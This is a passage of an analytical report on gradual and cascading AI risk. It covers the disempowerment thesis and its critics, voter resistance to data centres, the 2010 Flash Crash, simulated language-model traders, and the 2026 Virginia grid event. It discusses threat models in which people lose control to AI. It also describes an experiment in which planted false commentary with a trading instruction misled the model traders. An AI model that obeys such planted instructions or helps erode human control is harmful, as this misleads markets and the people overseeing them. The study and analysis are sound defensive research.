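The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes gradual change that ends in a sudden break. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which one superintelligent system causes directly, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

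Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers break in through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what to do. Governments, busy with crises at home, fail to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

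The simple cascade model shows how steady erosion can have a sudden effect. Suppose that closer ties between systems raise *m*, the number of further failures per failure, by 0.1 every few years:

| *m* | Expected total from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | no finite limit |

The first three steps together add fewer than four failures and would be easy to miss. The last step is no bigger than the others, but it removes the limit on the number of failures.

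Erosion can also make a change abrupt by slowing the response to it, even if the change itself happens no faster. If distrust and understaffing lengthen a government's response time from one month to six, a crisis that unfolds over three months becomes too fast for the government to handle.

Wages could follow a similar pattern. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. In this model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged the danger by their pay would feel safest shortly before the collapse.

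Kasirzadeh's scenario is less convincing than the mechanism it illustrates. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but her example involves a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere within months, but societies recovered, so it is no evidence that such a shock would be irreversible.

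### Resistance, and a break that comes before the technology

In Kasirzadeh's story people riot, but the riots only add to the damage. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both she and Kulveit's group include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that holds it back. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people in the past have often fought over new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s.

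People respond to what they believe a technology will do to them as well as to its actual effects. Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Beliefs about AI could divide society. People whose jobs or friendships depend on AI might defend it, while those who have lost work or independence might organise against it. These attachments may form early. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak.

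Countries would respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it. He therefore expects the loss of influence to follow many paths, which may branch, reverse or jump.

The largest jump would be what Jedlička calls a social singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI itself, such as an explosive growth in its intelligence. A social singularity is a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. Their reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protest and slow regulation. Because the reaction is to an expectation, it could come first and prevent the technological singularity, making the prediction self-defeating. It could also fail, and Jedlička notes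 that a government that crushes a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades.

He cites threshold models of collective behaviour to explain why such breaks are hard to foresee. In a simple model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, one person in a crowd of a hundred will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots. The two crowds would look almost identical in a survey. Public anger can build up unseen, like fragility in Kasirzadeh's account, and a small event can release it.

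Jedlička somewhat overstates his criticism. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and norms against excessive autonomy, which would hold the process back. They expect these measures to be stopgaps because companies and countries gain by evading them. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. A fairer criticism is that organised opposition does not change the outcome in either account.

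Whether resistance could slow the handover to AI depends largely on timing. It has a good chance if it comes while employers, tax offices and armies still depend on people. American screenwriters were able to strike over AI in 2023 because studios needed scripts. Once institutions no longer need people, strikes put little pressure on them. Even early resistance might not make change smoother, since a sudden ban could halt an industry that others already rely on, and a frightened government might automate its police faster.

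### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that data centres were also an issue in Democratic campaigns across Texas. The party's winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and its winning candidate for the Senate wanted to end a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion.

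This is the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual accounts. It is organised, grew within about a year, and targets something AI companies cannot do without. Voters also succeeded through an ordinary democratic channel.

But the votes are weak evidence of whether people would resist losing influence to AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. People might object to a warehouse or a chemical plant for the same reasons. The measures also came from places where opponents had already organised, so the margin does not represent the whole country. Rejecting a project does not stop the company from building in another town,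 or the town from letting software run its payroll. The votes were not a social singularity either, since voters were reacting mostly to effects they could already see, and AI development continued.

The result is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people still have influence but predict that it will fade as institutions need people less.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

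Other critics mainly doubt that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but asks how the rest would. If wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital, who could have AI invest for them. Like Shulman on the production web, Davidson doubts that a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers would compete until they lost control themselves. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

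He also argues that a gradual problem can wait, because people could study a slow loss of influence as it happened and use AI to help correct it, whereas a coup or a takeover may be impossible to stop by the time people notice it. This argument assumes that a gradual loss would be slow. Another reader of Kulveit's post thought that, at the pace of AI progress, it might take anything from a few months to several years. In that case, parliaments might have no more time to respond than in a crisis.

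Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership matters only as far as the state is willing to enforce it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who once had a large say in how it was spent and now has almost none. An AI system that serves a government department might likewise serve the department rather than the minister who nominally runs it. David Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

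The kings don't fit a theory of gradual loss well. A reader commenting on Davidson's essay pointed out that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and James II lost his throne, after each defied his parliament or assembly. Later British monarchs, with those examples in mind, gave up their remaining powers peacefully. On this reading, a few violent breaks caused much of the monarchs' loss of power, and the peaceful concessions followed. The aristocracy declined more gently. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of the paper, Matthew Barnett observed that few people regret that decline, so a slow and peaceful loss of human power might be acceptable too. His argument addresses whether the outcome would be bad rather than how fast it would come.

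A co-author of the paper answered Davidson's question about leaders more directly, arguing that some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards. Each such deal would put pressure on rivals to make a similar one. Davidson objected that a leader could instead hand over to an AI that shared the leader's aims. The co-author replied that such an AI might perform worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Christiano and Critch had reached much the same impasse over the production web. Resolving it depends on how much worse a trustworthy system would perform, which nobody has measured.

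Each side conceded something. Davidson found the gradual disempowerment thesis more convincing than he had expected when he tried to write the best version of it, in which people adopt beliefs that excuse the handover. Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complained that critics keep relying on some other part of society to solve the problem, with economists trusting the state to redistribute income and others trusting culture to restrain the state. But he conceded that his thesis matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first, and added that gradual disempowerment itself makes coups more likely.

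### What observations would favour each account

Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. These figures would show how far the handover had gone. They would not tell the accounts apart, because all of them expect AI to do more. The following observations would be more informative:

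| Observation | Account it would favour |
|---|---|
| Governments that depend less on taxes from wages respond less to public opinion, although elections continue | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Shocks of similar size spread to more sectors and take longer to repair | Kasirzadeh |
| Laws and investment change sharply after forecasts about AI, before AI has had much effect | Jedlička |
| Wealth and authority gather in a small group that can still overrule its AI systems | Davidson |

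Studies of individual users can supply only part of this evidence, because a person may think clearly and still have no bargaining power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how using language models can distort people's view of reality or lead them to judgements that are not authentically their own. It does not count deference to AI as harmful in itself, and it describes the loss of influence in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural.

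Texas could be an early test of the dispute over resistance. If the state restricts data centres and then relents as investment moves elsewhere, that would support Kulveit's view that competition weakens such measures. If the restrictions last and other states copy them, the feedback Jedlička describes would be working, at least while politicians still need the votes of people who pay electricity bills.

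## Financial markets: the 2010 Flash Crash and trading by language models

Trading is one of the few fields in which automated systems have already produced a fast cascade, and researchers can reconstruct it almost second by second from the exchange's records. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. The trading programs of 2010 were not AI agents, and the one that placed the largest order followed a single rule. The crash shows how quickly interacting programs can move a market, but not how language models would trade. The evidence on what many language models would do together comes from simulations.

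### A large order in a nervous market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and it traded only on one electronic exchange in Chicago. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, recounted in *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price.

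The company used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the program had a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Volume was a proxy for the number of willing buyers, which is usually higher in a busy market. Within the previous year, the same company had sold a similar amount by combining manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes.

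Trading volume is a poor guide to the number of buyers when traders are passing the same contracts around. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times in a minute, the recorded volume rises by 10,000 even though no new buyer has arrived, so the program sells 900 more contracts in the next minute.

### How fast traders passed contracts among themselves

Something like this happened in the E-mini. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues (2010) sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by trading behavior. Sixteen belonged to high-frequency traders, who buy and sell constantly but hold very little. These sixteen accounts traded over 1.4 million contracts that day, almost a third of all trading, but rarely held more than 3,000 at once. They bought from the large sellers, then quickly sold again, often to one another. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

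High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund company's order. Shortly before the price reached its lowest point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

The high-frequency traders behaved as they usually did. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the traders' holdings with prices second by second and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before. A strategy of holding very little works well as long as somebody else is willing to hold more. The crash is thus an example of an accident in which the parts work as usual and the harm comes from how they interact. In the 2010 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version,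 they were more cautious about cause and effect because prices and holdings influence each other.

Some investors kept buying during the crash, although accounts of it often say that buyers withdrew. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were building up lasting positions bought about 50,000 more contracts than they sold, ten times as many as in the same minutes on earlier days. But investors on the other side sold more than 80,000, fifteen times as many as usual, and the stock of waiting buy orders almost disappeared. By 2:45:28, buyers had standing offers for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. With so few offers left, even a small sale could push the price down a long way.

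### The five-second pause

The table gives the E-mini prices that Kirilenko and colleagues report, converted to New York time.

| Time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The rapid fall begins as the fund company's program starts to sell. |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The price has fallen 5.1%. |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | After a burst of sales, the exchange's software pauses trading. |
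| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes. |
| 2:45:38 | about the same | The price starts to rise quickly. |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price has almost returned to its starting level. |

The fall was fastest just before the pause. In about half a second, the sale of 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange. That was more than a fifth of the drop over the previous 13 minutes.

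A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The E-mini's circuit breaker blocked all trades for five seconds if the next trade would fall outside a six-point range. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving buyers time to return.

The trading data fit this explanation. In the 23 minutes after the pause, the large sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts, more than they had during the fall, though over a longer period. Buyers took them all while the price rose. The pause briefly stopped programs from reacting to each other's trades, which should reduce how many further sales each sale causes, but it did not end the selling. We can't tell from one crash whether the price would have recovered without the pause, because low prices also attract buyers. CME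 Group also had an interest in praising its own safeguard.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. Some traders had been buying cheap E-mini contracts and selling the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many small investors had also left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some companies under its own rules, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. A timeline from CME Group shows a trade in the consulting firm Accenture at one cent a share at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Such prices were possible because dealers could post "stub quotes", offers so far from a share's real value that nobody expects to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over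 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

### Disputes about the cause

The official report, which began its account with the fund company's order, relied partly on early work by Kirilenko's group, so the two sources are not independent. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the seller, Waddell & Reed, objected that its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily. But the day's volume is the wrong comparison, because the crash took only 13 minutes. Waddell & Reed's program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, equivalent to more than 40% of the net selling by large sellers.

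The data firm Nanex argued that the program never sold to waiting buyers and only posted offers for others to accept. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, they put more weight on a breakdown in trading between markets. Traders who buy on one exchange and sell on another normally give a seller access to buyers everywhere. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange. In INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers add that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

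The US government also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. His orders may have made the market look weaker, but the fund company's order and the shortage of buyers can explain the data without them. Chilton thought there was "no one culprit", and most of these explanations are compatible. The crash may have needed both a large order and a nervous market. The accounts differ on what set off the fall, but in all of them it was too fast for people to manage.

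### Why prices came back

The market had recovered long before regulators understood the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) shows that staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. The crash was therefore abrupt for the regulators, but the exchange could respond within a second because it had written its rule in advance. Bengio and colleagues want automatic responses of this kind for AI.

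The recovery depended on several features of the stock market. The companies had lost no factories or customers that afternoon, so their shares were worth about as much as before, and investors with cash could see this and buy. Exchanges could also cancel some trades, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel those more than 60% away from the earlier price. But an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half the earlier price lost that money for good, because a 50% drop was within the limit.

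In Critch's production web, by contrast, nobody outside the automated companies could restore the old arrangement. A fast cascade that reverses within an hour is good evidence that coupled programs can act faster than people can respond, but weak evidence that they can cause lasting change, because nothing in it makes the damage hard to undo.

Debt could supply that step. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell after a fall, even if prices would recover the next day, and a bank that has lent too much to such investors may fail. This can begin in a market without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds cut the borrowing they had used to buy British government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A few funds held most of these positions and followed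 similar strategies. Markets absorbed the sales, but the committee warned that disorderly selling could spread to other countries and raise borrowing costs.

The one lasting effect of the Flash Crash was tighter rules. US exchanges adopted Limit Up-Limit Down, a mechanism that can pause trading in individual shares. This loosened the coupling between programs, consistent with Perrow's observation that people tend to redesign such systems. A 2012 analysis published by CFA Institute predicted that the reforms would help but would not rule out another flash crash with a different trigger. One came the next year, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Prices dropped within minutes and then recovered.

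### Why more traders may not cancel out one another's errors

Language models can read news and commentary and trade on it, so false news matters more for them than for the simple programs of 2010. If each model misreads the news in its own way, their errors will largely cancel out, but adding more models won't reduce an error they all share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) works out how much difference it makes whether errors are shared.

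They split each trade into two parts. The first is a response to the gap between the price and the true value. For example, a trader who sees a share worth $120 priced at $100 buys it. The second is everything the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a shortage of cash or a persuasive news story. This second part is not always a mistake, since a trend can contain useful information. But if it is similar for every trader, it pushes the price in one direction.

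Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder, meaning the average squared distance from its mean, and let ρ be the average correlation between two traders. A correlation of 0 means that their remainders are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average across *N* traders adds up *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) shared terms, then divides by *N*²:

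Var = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first part of the result shrinks as the number of traders grows. The second part, ρσ², does not depend on *N* at all, so it sets a floor on the risk. With σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Number of traders | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

At ρ = 0.3, a thousand traders do no better than about three independent ones. In the prediction-market measurement mentioned earlier, ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which would correspond to a ρ of nearly 0.7.

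### Seven models and 64 scenarios

To measure ρ for real models, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then removed the part of the answers that the gap explained and compared what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models.

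Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. A pair's average capability score and whether both models came from the same company together accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation when the score came from a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 48% when it came from users' votes on which of two answers is better. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so a bank that bought its models from several companies would get less protection than it might expect. The floor was 0.010, roughly half the variance of a single model, which was 0.021.

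However, this does not yet show that better models create more risk. Seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. A weak model may also answer erratically, which would lower its correlation with every other model even if the capable ones shared no bias. Some of the similarity could be sensible, for instance if capable models all gave weight to the same analysts' views.

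The floor depends on σ² as well as ρ. If a new generation of models raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved σ², the floor would fall from 0.30 to 0.25, and the market would be safer. Ross and colleagues show how ρ changes with capability, but they give only one figure for σ², not one for each level of capability.

### Sound information and false commentary

The next two experiments used a simulated market with a single asset. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the others bought and sold at random. A market maker quoted prices and stood ready to trade with anyone. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The models received the current and recent prices, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

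With this information, the models improved the market, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the traders grew. This held for all three models tested, with five runs for each condition. In a market made up entirely of one model, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Gemini traded most aggressively on a given gap between price and value and Sonnet most cautiously. Similar behaviour helps when everyone has good information, but these models had been told roughly what the asset was worth, which real traders have to work out for themselves.

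In the last experiment, every model also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the comments were mixed and harmless. In the other, all eight contained a false claim that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. With harmless commentary, every trade moved the price towards the true value. With false commentary, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. When the true value jumped, the models concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold it.

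The price error rose steeply with the models' share of the market. When the whole market consisted of capable models that had all read the same false story, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

The size of this effect depends on a harsh set-up, in which the commentary was unanimous, came back every round and included an instruction, and no model could check it against another source. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times and did not test people, who also fall for false news. Wang and Saxena note that a fake press release in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The experiments also did not vary the number of traders, so the formula's central prediction remains untested in a market. They do show that the same agents can steady or destabilise a market depending on what they read, which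 a test of one model with good information would miss.

### Shared models or shared timing

If similar models are the danger, markets may need a greater variety of them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, reach this conclusion mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that society must limit its dependence on any one model beforehand. Their case is strongest for irreversible harm, since a monitor may notice the problem too late. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave it to others to fit the theory to real markets.

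Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reaches a different conclusion using a simulation of AI agents that manage investments for many clients. The model has 20 stocks and uses real price changes from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms opinions about the stocks and also follows automatic risk rules, such as selling when prices become volatile. Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that holds the same opinions but reviews each client only once a month, on staggered days. In bad weeks, the constantly active agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those the older advisers caused.

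Spreading the clients across more AI companies made almost no difference to these falls. In the simulation, shared opinions mostly led agents to sell one stock and buy another, while the risk rules led them to sell everything at the same time. Three changes to the automation reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients:

- giving different clients' risk rules different settings;
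- spreading each sale over several days;
- limiting how much of the market's trading the agents could do at once.

Many investors followed the same selling rule, with dangerous results, long before language models existed. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares using formulas that required selling as prices fell.

The two simulations disagree partly because they give the models different choices. The market that Ross and colleagues built has only one asset, so a model misled about it has nothing else to buy, whereas a model in Kohli's market can move its money to another stock. A false story about one company might therefore do limited damage to the wider market, while a false story about the whole economy could lead agents to sell everything, whatever their timing. Kohli's results come from one independent researcher and depend on an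 assumed formula for how far each sale moves the price.

The timing of sales also matters in the simulation by Wang and Saxena. Adding 400 agents that behaved like a language model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash modelled on 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. In another test, agents reacted to a fake headline, and the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs because all the agents' orders arrived within a single round of decisions. The five-second pause of 2010 therefore does not guarantee that today's circuit breakers would stop a crash caused by AI agents. Automatic halts and strict loss limits did work, provided that they operated outside the language model and did not have to wait for its decisions.

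### The Bank of England's assessment and its planned tests

How urgent this is depends on how many institutions already let such models trade. In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that anyone was using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system as a whole. Few firms used it to approve loans, price insurance or make core trading decisions, mainly because they did not trust systems whose behaviour they could not explain or predict. This caution is evidence against the argument that competition forces every firm to hand over control as soon as it can.

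The committee did not expect the caution to last. It judged that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, because firms wanted to use more advanced AI, and better models would change how they weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. It also pointed out that a firm considers its own gains and losses, and may ignore the harm if its agents make markets more prone to sharp movements. It therefore asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, to study AI agents in payments and financial markets.

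According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the head of the American markets regulator 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents. The Robinhood accounts mentioned earlier belong to ordinary investors in the United States, so a survey of British banks would not cover them. Adoption could therefore spread quickly outside the firms that supervisors know best.

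A committee of British MPs had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, and had called for AI-specific stress tests, which examine how financial firms would cope with a severe shock. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that staff were using scenarios to examine how AI might affect the economy and markets, and were adding AI to tests of how firms would handle cyberattacks and breakdowns. The Bank was also working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents herd, meaning they all buy or sell together, and when this makes a crisis worse. Breeden promised a new survey in 2026 of how financial firms use AI, and a report from a group of industry experts whose subjects included AI-driven contagion between markets.

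The simulations could explore building public policy into the agents' goals as a safeguard. For example, an agent might aim to avoid deepening a crash as well as to make money. But the owner of a restrained agent would lose money if rival agents kept selling, so few firms would choose one unless a rule bound their competitors too. Any measurable definition of "deepening a crash" would also be only a proxy for the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

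Limits outside the agents avoid that problem because they don't rely on an agent's judgement, but firms have to install them. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no way to shut down an AI model in an emergency, or no procedure for reporting its failures. Ross and colleagues want regulators to measure how similarly different firms' models behave, since no firm can see this from its own tests. The Bank's simulations could help settle which safeguard deserves priority if they varied the agents' information separately from the timing of their trades. If staggering the trades prevented a crash even when every agent had read the same false story, regulators would have little reason to tell firms which models to use.

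## The power grid: data centres that disconnected together in July 2026

A power grid is as tightly coupled as any financial market, but the machines connected to it react to voltage instead of prices. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia, and within two minutes data centres across the area had switched to their own batteries and generators. The grid lost about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, but there was no blackout.

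Protection devices disconnected the data centres according to fixed settings, such as a voltage limit. AI made none of these decisions, although some of the data centres run AI models. The event shows what can happen when many machines respond in the same way to the same signal, but not how AI agents would respond.

### Voltage, frequency and ride-through

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. It varies from place to place, and too much or too little can damage equipment. A short circuit briefly lowers the voltage nearby. A sudden drop in demand raises the voltage because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators use capacitor banks to raise the local voltage and reactors to lower it.

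Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, which is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is almost the same everywhere. It rises when demand drops suddenly, because the generators speed up, and falls when a power station fails, because the remaining generators slow down.

Short circuits, which engineers call faults, are common on power lines and make the voltage dip. Automatic breakers disconnect the line within a few hundredths of a second, then reconnect it in case the fault has gone, as it often has after a lightning strike. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line once more. Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during such a disturbance, as a lamp does when it flickers but stays on.

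### Two minutes in northern Virginia

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, and Dominion, the local power company. A conductor on a 230,000-volt line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. The breakers cleared the fault in two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second. They then tried to reconnect the line, as designed, and met the same fault each time.

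| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The breakers disconnect the line, reconnect it at once and disconnect it again. |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at each end try again in turn and reopen. |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW leave the grid. |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The breakers make their last attempts and lock the line out. |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres using another 1,099 MW leave. A capacitor bank disconnects. |
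| 7:57:54 to 7:59:55 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect and two reactors connect, which lowers the voltage. |

Dominion lost 22% of its demand, and the frequency reached 60.092 cycles per second. PJM's operators told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (the standard allows 30). The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion measured a net drop of 3,869 MW and PJM measured 3,779 MW. Some demand may have returned between the waves, though neither company gives that explanation. The times also differ, since PJM's measurements show that its full drop had happened by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's log records the second wave.

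Whether the event was a cascade depends on what caused the second wave of disconnections. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* explains that the first wave raised the voltage, which made the second group disconnect. If the first wave caused all of the second, then *m*, the number of further failures per failure, was about 0.37 when counted in megawatts. That is well below the threshold of 1, and the cascade stopped after the second wave. But Dominion's log is also consistent with another explanation. In the 15 seconds before the second wave, the breakers tried twice more to reconnect the line and failed, so those data centres may have reacted to new voltage dips rather than to the earlier disconnections. That would be a correlated failure with a repeated trigger. Making data centres more tolerant of high voltage would prevent the kind of cascade PJM describes,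 but dealing with repeated dips would take different settings or fewer attempts to reconnect.

### Why the data centres left together

A smaller event two years earlier offers the best evidence of how this happens. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on another 230,000-volt line in the eastern grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards for power grids, reconstructed what followed in its *Incident Review*. The breakers' attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 thousandths of a second, but each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres that their own equipment had disconnected.

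When voltage dips, a data centre's backup system takes over within moments. A battery system usually returns the building to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Other systems use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch these back by hand. NERC also found that some data centres count the dips and, after a set number (typically three within a minute), stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them. In 2024, when the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

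Counting dips makes sense for a building because three in a minute suggest that the grid is in trouble, and reconnecting a line several times makes sense for a power company because many faults are brief. The combination caused the problem, so this was the kind of accident Dulac and colleagues describe, in which every component works. The 2026 log fits the same pattern, since the first wave came soon after the third and fourth faults. PJM has said only that poor ride-through was the likely cause.

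In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that so many buildings reacted alike partly because companies copied the same reference designs from one campus to the next as the industry grew. He writes that no individual setting was wrong. Each owner has good reason to choose sensitive settings, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while an interruption to the servers can be very expensive. The grid then has to handle the sudden drop in demand when many data centres disconnect at once.

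The concentration of data centres in one area also increased the risk. Wharton's document puts the maximum demand of those in Loudoun County alone at about 4,250 MW, so a single broken line can cause a voltage dip at many of them. If the same data centres were spread across the country, one dip would not reach them all.

### Early warnings and slow rules

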